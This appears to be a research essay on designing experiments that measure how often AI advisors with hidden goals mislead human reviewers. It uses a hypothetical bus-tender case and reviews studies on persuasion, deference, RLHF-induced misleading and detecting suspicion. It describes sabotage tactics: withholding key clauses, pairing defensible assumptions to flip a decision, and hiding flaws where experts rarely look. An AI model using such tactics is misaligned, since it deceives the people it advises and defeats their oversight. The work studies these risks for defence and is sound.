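The 86% measures deference to the agent, not error. Both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly, so an analyst who followed it every time could still have produced good work. The figure therefore doesn't show how often specialists would accept a bad option from an agent attempting sabotage.

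Having a view beforehand helped only a little. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. If the agent agreed with them in about half the cases, they ended up with its option about 77% of the time, and analysts who had not stated a preference must have followed it in more than 86% of decisions. Those without a stated preference may also have known or cared least about the question, so this doesn't prove that stating a preference protects people.

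The final recommendation varied less with the agent's preference. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. With 50 people, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers think the final recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on how effective the programme had to be to justify its cost.

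A saboteur could still exploit this kind of deference. Suppose the bus tender gave today's battery price of €90,000 but not the price in six years. The advisor could argue that battery prices will halve by then and that the city should discount future costs by 3% a year. A procurement officer might reasonably accept either assumption. Together, the two assumptions cut the replacement bill from €1.8 million to about €750,000. That is less than the €800,000 saved on the purchase, so South becomes the cheaper bid.

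Designers who want to count bad decisions have to rule out this kind of argument, for example by putting a fixed future price in the file. Otherwise, experts may choose South for reasons the designers cannot call wrong. An experiment that allows such arguments can still be useful, but it needs a random lean like the one in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* and should report its result as deference.

The analysts who used the agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of the 50 made serious errors in method. Those who worked without it took 90 minutes, and 6 of the 11 made serious errors. The second group had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not be the reason for the difference. Designers can avoid this problem by deciding at random who gets an advisor.

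### Country and subject

Most large studies of manipulation use online participants, who vary. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two food supplements. They then either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or read a set of cards. Both the model's messages and the cards favored one side, so the study compares one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

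Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than the others to act and to commit money, even though their existing beliefs had strengthened less. An experiment that measured only opinions could therefore rank the countries in the opposite order from one that measured actions. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in 9 of 14 comparisons.

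The country comparisons combined the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they show that responses differed by country, but not that the AI had more influence in one country than another. Some groups may be more willing to sign petitions or spend a bonus regardless of the AI. A sabotage experiment in several countries needs an honest baseline in each one to separate the AI's influence from these differences.

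The differences between subjects also depend partly on what the model was compared with. The model did worst on health, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

Telling the model to use manipulative tactics made no significant difference on policy, but it strengthened more people's existing beliefs on investments and changed more people's minds on health. Policy conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, while those in which it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

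Reviewers trained to detect deception by looking for pressure, guilt and false urgency will find none of them in a calm message saying that both manufacturers guarantee their batteries. Training reviewers to look for what the advisor has left out would probably be more useful.

### Screening reviewers

Job titles and years of service are easy to ask about, but they only roughly indicate each of the four kinds of expertise. The table lists some alternatives.

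| Expertise | How to screen for it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | A short quiz on facts that are not in the file | Higher pay and a small pool of candidates |
| Practice at the task | Number of similar cases in the past year, and one case without an advisor | Extra time, and tired reviewers |
| Experience with AI advice | Questions about what people use AI for and how often they check it | Little money, but self-reports are unreliable |
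| Training to expect deception | Work history, or a briefing for a random half of reviewers | More false alarms, and a risk of revealing the purpose |

A quiz on subject knowledge must not point to the flaw. Asking candidates how long bus batteries last would lead them all to check the guarantee clause. Questions about charging times or service contracts can test the same background without drawing attention to that clause.

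Recent practice may matter more than years of experience. *Reading volume affects mammography performance*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which radiologists who read fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year performed worse than those who read more. The low-volume readers did not necessarily improve over their careers. Likewise, an officer with 20 years' service who handles one tender a year might do no better than a junior colleague who handles 30.

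A trial case without an advisor tests knowledge and practice together. It may also identify people who are likely to follow bad advice, since Zewe reports that the participants who deferred most to the AI in the dermatology study did worst without it. The case should involve a different kind of purchase, and designers should run it on another day if it takes more than a few minutes.

Designers could test experience with AI more directly by giving candidates several pieces of good and bad advice and seeing which they accept, but the test would change how much candidates trust the advisor. Ten correct suggestions at the start helped to gain the radiologists' trust, and a few obvious errors could reduce it. Questions about AI use are less informative but safer, and they belong after the main task, where they can't influence it. Designers can then use the answers to compare reviewers, but not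 to choose them.

Randomly assigning reviewers to a briefing on deception is a better way to test the effect of such training than recruiting fraud investigators, who differ from other people in many other ways. Half the reviewers could spend twenty minutes learning how advisors mislead by omission, while the other half learn about something unrelated. The designers would have to brief the group that receives honest advice in the same way, because reviewers who expect deception may reject good advice too. A general warning may not be enough. Requarth describes an experiment in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's opinions even when researchers had warned them about the bias.

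Experts also cost more. If students earn €15 an hour and procurement officers €80, an hour with 200 reviewers costs €3,000 for students and €16,000 for officers. Recruiting enough experts may be harder than paying them. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists, Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians, and *Who's Aligned to Whom?* had 50 specialists with an agent. With 25 reviewers in each group, the 28-point excess sabotage in the bus example would have a margin of error of about 25 points, compared with about 12 points with 100 in each group.

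### When online participants are enough

Online participants are enough when the decision needs no background beyond what the file explains. For example, a tender file could state that a bus can't run on a battery older than its guarantee. Many people would then have the patience and arithmetic skills to find the clause. Online participants are also the right choice if the real overseers are members of the public, such as people who use an AI model to choose a phone contract.

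Non-specialist reviewers are useful for comparing two models, or for testing whether a longer deadline or a larger bonus makes a difference, because these comparisons need many people and every group can be drawn from the same pool. As with any pool, the ranking of the models may not hold for other reviewers, such as specialists.

Designers can infer more about specialists from a low sabotage rate among online participants than from a high one. If members of the public catch nearly every flaw in an hour, procurement officers probably would too in the same time, but the officers might still catch the flaws if the public misses most of them. The exception is advice that misleads only people with some knowledge, such as the argument about discount rates, which a student might ignore because it is hard to follow.

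Specialists are necessary for claims about experts and their workplaces, and also when lay people can't solve the problem at all. Designers can check whether lay people can solve it by giving the tender to some participants with no advisor and no time limit. If those participants do no better than guessing, online reviewers in the main experiment can only decide whether to trust the advisor, and the sabotage rate will measure how trusting they are.

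Using both students and procurement officers can save money. Designers might run eight groups of students to learn how time and pay affect the results, then give 40 or 50 officers the one combination of time and pay that matches their office. A small group of students should repeat that combination alongside the officers, with the same instructions and the same pay relative to their usual wages. An hour's lesson on lifetime costs could give online participants some of the knowledge they lack, but it could not replace years of practice.

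### Experts in a hurry

Experts who have too little time may perform like novices, but this is a hypothesis. van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, cites reviews that conclude over-reliance is more common under time pressure and affects even highly experienced people. These findings don't show whether time pressure removes the experts' advantage. Rosbach and colleagues put pathology specialists under time pressure but didn't compare them with novices, and Qazi and colleagues gave every physician the same time limit.

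The detection curve shows how this could happen. Suppose procurement officers can recognise 95% of flaws and find them in an average of 8 minutes, while students can recognise 60% and take an average of 20 minutes.

| Checking time | Flaws missed by officers | Flaws missed by students | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 79% | 94% | 15 points |
| 10 minutes | 32% | 76% | 44 points |
| 30 minutes | 7% | 53% | 46 points |

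With two minutes, officers and students both miss most of the flaws because neither group has had time to use what it knows. If everyone needs those two minutes just to understand what the bids offer, officers will find no more flaws than students do. Officers who have found nothing might then follow the advisor about as often as students do.

There is also a good argument that a short limit makes experience more valuable. Sánchez describes how experienced doctors store much of their knowledge as patterns, which lets them recognise a disease quickly. Similarly, an officer who always starts with the guarantee terms could find the clause in the first minute, while a student is still reading the introduction. The effect probably depends on whether the flaw is where experts habitually look, and a capable saboteur would try to put it somewhere else.

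Testing the hypothesis requires eight groups, one for each combination of reviewer (student or officer), time limit (short or long) and advisor (honest or sabotaging). If the hypothesis is correct, the officers' excess sabotage will be well below the students' under the long limit and close to it under the short one. The short limit should still leave reviewers enough time to catch some flaws. If nobody catches any in two minutes, the officers will match the students only because the task is impossible for both.

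## Comparing with honest advice, other models and human persuaders

Every design so far includes a group with an honest advisor, because a sabotage rate includes mistakes that reviewers would have made anyway. To study other questions, the bus experiment could also include students with no advisor, students whose advisor is wrong by accident, and students advised by a different model or a person in place of the original model.

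### What each comparison removes

Suppose the designers add two groups of students and give both the same tender file and thirty-minute limit. The sabotage rate is still 46%.

| Group | Chose South | Gap to the sabotage group | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advisor | 18% | 28 points | The whole effect of the hidden goal |
| No advisor | 30% | 16 points | The harm compared with leaving students alone |
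| Advisor wrong by accident | 37% | 9 points | What intent adds to being wrong |

The extra groups show where the 28 points of excess sabotage come from. Twelve points (30 minus 18) come from the saboteur withholding help that an honest advisor would have given. Seven (37 minus 30) come from receiving wrong advice of any kind, and the remaining nine come from whatever the saboteur does to stop students noticing the sabotage.

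The 16-point gap is the relevant comparison for an office deciding whether to use an AI advisor at all, since its alternative is no advisor. The gap can't isolate the effect of the hidden goal, because advice changes decisions even when the advisor has no hidden goal. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested ordinary AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from the option they first leaned towards, even though the AI was sycophantic, flattering them and mostly offering reasons for what they already thought. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened the effect.

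The honest baseline depends on the advisor's manner as well as its honesty. An advisor that agrees with whatever a student says first will probably correct fewer mistakes than a blunt one, which would raise the baseline and lower excess sabotage. The designers should use the same model in both groups, with the same instructions about tone and length, and change only the goal.

Researchers could create an advisor that is wrong by accident by giving an honest model a copy of the tender file without pages 41 and 56. The honest model would recommend South in good faith, and its advice would have the same flaw as the saboteur's. The two advisors would differ when a student asked how long the guarantees last, because the honest model would admit that it couldn't find the answer. If the saboteur can pick its own flaw, the nine-point gap also includes its skill at picking one. The medical experiments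 with wrong suggestions had no model trying to protect the errors, so they measured over-reliance but not deception.

An equal time limit is hardest to define for students without an advisor. Suppose the other groups spend ten minutes in the chat and twenty with the file. Giving the unadvised students twenty minutes isolates the effect of the advice. Giving them thirty shows what an office would gain by dropping the advisor, because its staff would get the chat time back. If the clause takes 20 minutes to find on average, the extra ten minutes cut the share of students who miss it from 37% to 22%.

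### Excess sabotage worked out

In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 233 people each made three decisions, and a neutral agent served as the honest baseline. The journal version, published in *PNAS* in September 2026, found that a hidden aim raised preference for the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in the money problems and 20 in the emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). An earlier preprint gives the separate rates for a comparison of this kind.

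| Switched to a harmful option (preprint) | Plain hidden-aim agent | Neutral agent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money problems | 61.4% | 28.3% | 33.1 points |
| Emotional problems | 42.3% | 12.8% | 29.5 points |

These are not quite sabotage rates. They count switches to any of the three harmful options, although the agent was mainly promoting one.

The preprint's abstract gives different rates for the money problems, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would make the excess 26.5 points. The journal's figures replace both sets. Nearly all of the change is in the neutral agent's rate. An error in the honest baseline changes excess sabotage as much as an equal error in the sabotage rate, so designers need to take as much care over the honest group as the sabotage group.

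The baseline also affects which kind of decision looks more vulnerable. In the table, the rate of harmful switches with the hidden-aim agent is 19 points higher for money decisions, but participants also made far more harmful switches about money with the neutral agent, and the two excess figures are less than 4 points apart. The journal's estimates are 18 points apart, so money decisions probably were more vulnerable, but the raw rates alone are not enough to establish this.

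In the money problems, people who talked to the neutral agent switched to a harmful option 28.3% of the time and to the best option 31.7% of the time. That is a high baseline of harmful switches for an agent that was supposed to help. Sabour and colleagues suspect that the model was biased. Participants may also have been unsure of their ratings and changed them for no particular reason. A group that rated the options twice without talking to anyone would have separated these explanations. If that group had also switched to harmful options 28% of the time, talking to the neutral agent would not have caused the switches.

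Newspaper reports can make such effects look bigger than they are. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported that people chose unfavourable options five to eight times more often. If 28% of people do so with a neutral agent, five times as many would be 140%, which is impossible. The journal's figure refers to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the bus experiment, the odds of choosing South are 46 to 54 with the saboteur and 18 to 82 with the honest advisor. The odds are 3.9 times as high with the saboteur, but the rate is 2.6 times as high.

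Excess sabotage also has less room to grow when the honest baseline is high. One remedy is to divide it by the share of reviewers who choose correctly with honest advice:

(sabotage rate − honest baseline) / (1 − honest baseline)

For the bus experiment, this gives 28/82, or 34%. If the saboteur never leads anyone to a good decision who would have made a bad one with honest advice, this is the share of good decisions that it spoiled. The preprint's figures give shares of 46% for money problems and 34% for emotional ones. Reports should still give both original rates, because readers can't work them out from the share.

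### Models that mislead without a hidden goal

A model with no hidden goal can also mislead reviewers if its training has made wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now long out of date. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. Reviewers judged answers from before and after this training without being told which were which. They had 3 minutes for an answer about a long passage and 10 minutes for a computer program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

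Training barely made the answers more accurate, but reviewers approved them more often. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. For questions about passages, the same comparison showed a rise from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training signal and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

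Lack of effort doesn't explain the result for programs. Reviewers ran slightly more tests on programs from the trained model and spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 seconds on programs the model wrote before training. The same comparison is of little use for the passage questions, because reviewers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained and couldn't have spent longer on the more misleading answers.

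Wen and colleagues note that they did not vary the reviewers' ability, and they did not vary the time limits either. The experiment therefore can't show whether an expert given an hour would have accepted more of the model's wrong programs after training than before it.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was faulty. The software cut the passages so short that nearly nine in ten examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it also truncated about a third of the programming problems. The system that scored the answers was not given the passages, so it could reward arguments only for being plausible, whether or not they were true. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, though their paper does not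 mention this.

The critics then retrained a model on the passage questions with one of the two training signals. They supplied the missing text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to guessing but the original pattern still did not return, so the first result was evidently sensitive to changes in the setup.

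Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the tests with human reviewers, and they accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading people. The finding that reviewers accepted more wrong answers from the trained models therefore stands, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training caused the change. Any comparison of two models has this weakness, because random assignment can show that one model misled reviewers more often, but not which difference between the models was responsible.

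Two models may also differ in how well they advise when honest, so each needs its own honest baseline. Suppose 44% of students choose South when a newer model has the hidden goal and 8% do when it is honest. Its sabotage rate is slightly lower than the first model's 46%, but its excess sabotage is 36 points instead of 28. Students make fewer bad choices with the newer model in either role, but giving it the hidden goal increases bad choices by more. Even when the models are tested under identical conditions, their ranking may hold only for the time limit used, as it did for models A and B.

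### Paid human persuaders

Comparing a model with a human persuader makes its score easier to interpret. Organisations already have some protection against dishonest salespeople, but a model that misled staff no more often than a salesperson might still need new precautions because it can talk to thousands of people at once.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes an unusually complete quiz experiment. Each of the 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers. Some worked alone, some chatted with a paid human persuader, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew only that the persuader's input might or might not be helpful.

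| Share of wrong answers | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| No persuader | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 44.9% | 37.6% |

If the first row is the honest baseline, excess sabotage is 27.3 points for Claude and 15.6 for the human persuaders. Compared with working alone, Claude's deception added 15.1 points of wrong answers and the humans' added 7.8. Claude's lead over people is about 12 points against the honest baseline but only 7 against working alone, because Claude was also better at helping. The first row is a generous baseline, since the truthful persuaders already knew the right answer to most questions. An honest advisor in an office would have to work it out and would sometimes fail.

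Assigning the direction at random lets each direction serve as the comparison for the other, without a separate neutral advisor. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, used the same idea for choices with no right answer. Their analysts picked an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. The quiz takers were better able to resist persuasion, perhaps because they already knew many of the answers.

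Quiz takers with a persuader, whether Claude or a human, had to spend at least two minutes on each question and could spend up to three. Those working alone could move on after 20 seconds, so the middle row of the table comes from people who may have thought for less time. More thought probably helps little with general knowledge, but in a tender review the same difference could spoil the comparison. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the unadvised group an unrelated conversation of the same length.

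The incentives were also unequal. Fifty of the 354 human persuaders won a £10 bonus (about one in seven), as did fifty of the 708 quiz takers who had a persuader (about one in fourteen). The people deceiving therefore had about twice the expected bonus of the people trying to resist.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. People followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often on the first question, but the lead fell by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had confidently rejected one of its false claims, the rate at which they followed it on later questions fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while human persuaders had no such drop after similar failures.

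An experiment with one decision per reviewer would have found a larger lead than one with ten. But how much the lead shrinks may depend on how easily reviewers can tell that the advisor is misleading them. Many people could answer some of the quiz questions from memory, so Claude's deception was sometimes obvious. In the emotional problems that Sabour and colleagues used, people made more harmful switches in later scenarios, although that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

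A second quiz experiment tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Its overall results are hard to compare with Claude's because the second quiz replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Deception by DeepSeek cut people's accuracy by 17.5 points compared with working alone, while deception by Claude cut it by 15.1. On the types of question that both quizzes included, people accepted the wrong answer 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 40.0% with Claude. That difference could be chance, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

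### Experts and writing speed

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with much stronger human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The ratings were opinions with no right answer, so the experiment measured persuasion, not sabotage.

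The models moved opinions further than every group of people.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

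A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far people changed their minds.

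Both versions of the comparison are fair, but they answer different questions. An office worried about what a model could do in a 15-minute chat should let it write at full speed, since a real saboteur would. Researchers who want to know whether the model argues better per word than a human should match the length and speed of the replies as well as the time allowed. The same choice arises when comparing two models if one writes much longer replies.

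Slow replies could also give reviewers time to check facts, a benefit that the opinion experiment did not measure. Six replies at 95 seconds each would give a bus student nine and a half minutes of waiting, enough to look through much of the tender file. With a fast model, the student would have to stop reading the chat to check anything. Designers who compare models with people should therefore record how much reviewers check while waiting.

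Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7. In the lottery-prize experiment from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, neither AI nor human advice clearly changed donations, even though people judged the AI more convincing. The most likely explanation is that those advisors were not trying to raise money, whereas Hackenburg's AI and canvassers were. An advisor's influence when it has no goal is therefore a poor guide to its influence when it is pursuing one, and so are ratings of how convincing it is.

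### What an equal clock leaves open

Giving all reviewers the same time limit prevents one advisor from looking better merely because its reviewers had less time, but the difference between two advisors can still depend on how long that limit is. Suppose a model and a human persuader hide the same flaw equally well, and reviewers take 20 minutes on average to find it. Among reviewers who haven't found it, the model persuades 90% and the human 60%.

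| Checking time for both | Sabotage rate, model | Sabotage rate, human | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 47% | 23 points |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| 60 minutes | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

Each row is a fair comparison, and both persuaders stay the same across rows. The model's lead shrinks because fewer reviewers are left to persuade. Researchers could report that the model is far more dangerous than a person if they set a five-minute limit, or that there is no detectable difference if they allow an hour.

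The ratio between the two rates stays at 1.5 throughout, so designers can use the ratio as a rough test. If it is about the same under a short and a long limit, the advisors probably differ mainly in how well they persuade. If it changes, they probably also differ in how well they hide flaws, or one of them becomes more persuasive as the conversation continues. In those cases, the advisor that does better under a short limit can also do worse under a long one. A human persuader who needs a minute and a half per reply can send at most three replies in a five-minute chat, so a model's lead there is weak evidence of how the two would compare over an afternoon of negotiation.

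The delay between the advice and the decision matters too. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over the human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points. A student who signs for South at the end of the chat decides before the advisor's influence can fade. A city council that votes on the contract weeks later might be harder to steer, unless it relies on a recommendation that the student wrote on the day of the chat.

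## Measuring whether reviewers noticed

A sabotage rate doesn't show whether the reviewers who chose badly suspected the advisor. Of the 46 bus students who chose South with the sabotaging advisor, 41 suspected nothing and five were suspicious but signed anyway.

An office would need different remedies for these two failures. The 41 students needed help noticing that something was wrong, perhaps from a tool that checks the advisor's claims against the file. The other five may have had no time to confirm their suspicion, or may have thought the advisor was biased but right about South. A rule letting staff pass doubtful cases to a colleague might have been enough for them. The 41 cases are also stronger evidence of deception than the five, because an advisor can persuade someone who distrusts it with good arguments, without hiding its aim.

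In many psychology experiments, suspicion is a nuisance. In *Joy and compassion as prosocial antidotes to aggression*, raters scored interviews from 0 (not suspicious) to 2 (highly suspicious), and the researchers excluded people who had seen through a staged provocation. Doing the same in the bus experiment would remove the students whom the advisor failed to deceive, raising the sabotage rate from 46% to 52% and excess sabotage from 28 to 34 percentage points.

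### Distrusting advice and still following it

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people learn of an advisor's aim during the conversation. Their 488 American participants asked an AI agent for advice on one of eight topics, such as overwork or trusting companies with personal data. The researchers had told the agent to steer everyone towards a harmful view without revealing that it had an agenda. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, an interface called DISARM labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could open them to read about the likely hidden motive. The other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

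Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging seven to ten messages. Their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points in the agent's direction without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

The warnings changed what people thought of the agent more than what they planned to do. They lowered trust in its good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but the intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. After the researchers revealed the hidden aim to everyone, the average intention to act among people who had seen no warnings fell only from 4.24 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale. Some of the advice may have been worth taking whatever the motive behind it, but a suspicious reviewer may still not reject the advice.

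### Where checking breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how far people got through the several steps of noticing a flaw. Each of 36 participants with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks using an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions. They had no fixed time limit and moved on when the tests passed and they were satisfied.

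The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

| Furthest step | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28. In five attempts, they had the evidence but didn't see what it meant. In four others, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

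Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a defect. For 34 of the 43 missed defects, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The difference was clearest when comparing each participant's own ratings. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they caught. This comparison requires more than one decision per reviewer.

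Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect, and people who had spotted something odd had a reason to keep looking, so the difference doesn't show that those who missed the defect would have caught it with five more minutes.

The agent in this study had no hidden goal, so the results concern whether people noticed errors, not whether they suspected intent. A student may find the guarantee clause and choose North, but assume the advisor failed to mention the clause out of carelessness. Designers of a sabotage experiment should therefore ask separately whether reviewers found a flaw and whether they thought the advisor was steering them.

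### Suspicion takes time

A short time limit probably reduces suspicion more than it reduces detection, because people usually need to find something wrong before they wonder about the motive. For example, students might take 20 minutes on average to find the guarantee clause, then five more to remember what the advisor told them and ask themselves why it left the clause out.

| Time limit | Found the clause | Had time to suspect the advisor |
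|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 39% | 22% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 71% |

Only a little over half of the students who find the clause have time to become suspicious when the limit is ten minutes, compared with more than nine in ten when it is thirty. The advisor behaves the same way in both cases, so a low suspicion rate under a short limit is poor evidence that a model is subtle.

Students also need time to act on a suspicion. A student who starts to distrust the advisor in the ninth minute of ten doesn't have time to search sixty pages, and may sign for South because they have no better option. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues varied the time limit, so the size of these effects is unknown.

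The questionnaire should have no time limit. But a student may become suspicious only while filling it in, after signing. Designers should ask whether the doubt arose before or after the choice, and count only earlier doubts as a failure to act on suspicion.

### Four ways of asking

An open question, such as "What did you think of the advisor?", suggests the least to reviewers and is most useful when asked first. Before revealing the AI's aim, Smith and colleagues asked participants what they thought it was trying to achieve. However, participants had already rated its intentions and how biased its advice was, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers used the answers only for exploration and did not report how many participants were suspicious.

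Asking reviewers to list their thoughts will miss some suspicion. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore showed each person one of six videos, including lectures, political speeches and a satirical news report, and had them list their thoughts. Few expressed any disbelief except about the satire. This fits truth-default theory, which holds that people accept what they are told as honest until something triggers doubt. But some viewers may have had doubts and written about something else.

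People also keep quiet about things they have noticed. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had participants choose the more beautiful of two photographs and then explain their choice. In 8 of 30 rounds, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants often noticed the swap without mentioning it. Their pupils widened in the swapped rounds whether or not they reported the swap, although this could also reflect surprise that never became conscious. A questionnaire offered several reasons for silence, including "I thought I pressed the wrong key" and "I thought it was part of the experiment". A bus student might similarly mistake a vague reply about guarantees for a software fault.

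Raters have to decide which open-ended answers count as suspicion. They should not know which group an answer came from, because "It seemed keen on South" reads more like suspicion to a rater who knows that the advisor was a saboteur.

A rating scale avoids this problem but suggests to participants that the advice might be biased. Participants who saw no warnings in the DISARM study rated the advice 4.30 out of 7 for bias, just above the midpoint. The study had no honest advisor for comparison, so it is unclear whether they suspected this agent or would have given any AI a similar rating when asked about bias.

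A button that reviewers can press during the task records when they become suspicious, before they know how the experiment ends. But reviewers who see a button marked "Report the advisor" also learn that there may be something to report, which could lower the sabotage rate by making everyone check harder. A button marked "Ask for a second opinion" is less of a hint, since reviewers might also press it over a confusing price list, and real offices often have something like it. Some reviewers should work without the button, so that experimenters can check whether it changes reviewers' choices.

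Counting accusations in the chat can't replace asking participants whether they noticed the sabotage. Even participants who saw the DISARM warnings challenged the agent's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, and they questioned the substance of its advice about six times as often.

Hindsight distorts answers to questions asked after disclosure. When Smith and colleagues told the participants who had seen no warnings what the agent had been doing, their average bias rating rose from 4.30 to 5.28, though the advice was the same. The researchers had asked for their current opinion. Someone asked "Did you notice?" at that point would have to recall what they thought before the disclosure changed their opinion. Grassi and colleagues partly checked such claims by asking people to pick out the swapped photographs. Similarly, a bus student who claims to have noticed should at least be able to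 name the guarantees.

Designers can combine these methods by starting with vague questions and becoming more specific. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* used a "funnelling" interview after a staged party where participants could observe signs of sexual assault. Interviewers first asked for general impressions, and mentioned uncomfortable behaviour only to participants who had not raised it. Designers could first ask the bus students an open question about the advisor, then ask whether anything in its advice seemed one-sided. Finally, they could tell the students that some advisors had instructions to mislead, and ask how likely it is that theirs did. Each answer should be locked before the next question appears, and both groups should get all the questions.

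### Separating better judgement from more suspicion

Reviewers who distrust every advisor will also distrust honest ones, so more suspicion isn't necessarily better. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to say yes.

The hit rate is the share of reviewers with a sabotaging advisor who suspect it. The false-alarm rate is the share with an honest advisor who suspect it. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is

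d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

It is zero when reviewers suspect honest and sabotaging advisors equally often. The criterion, *c*, measures their reluctance to say yes:

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Suppose reviewers are suspicious at these rates under a short and a long time limit.

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 30% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.67 |
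| *c* | 0.90 | 0.34 |

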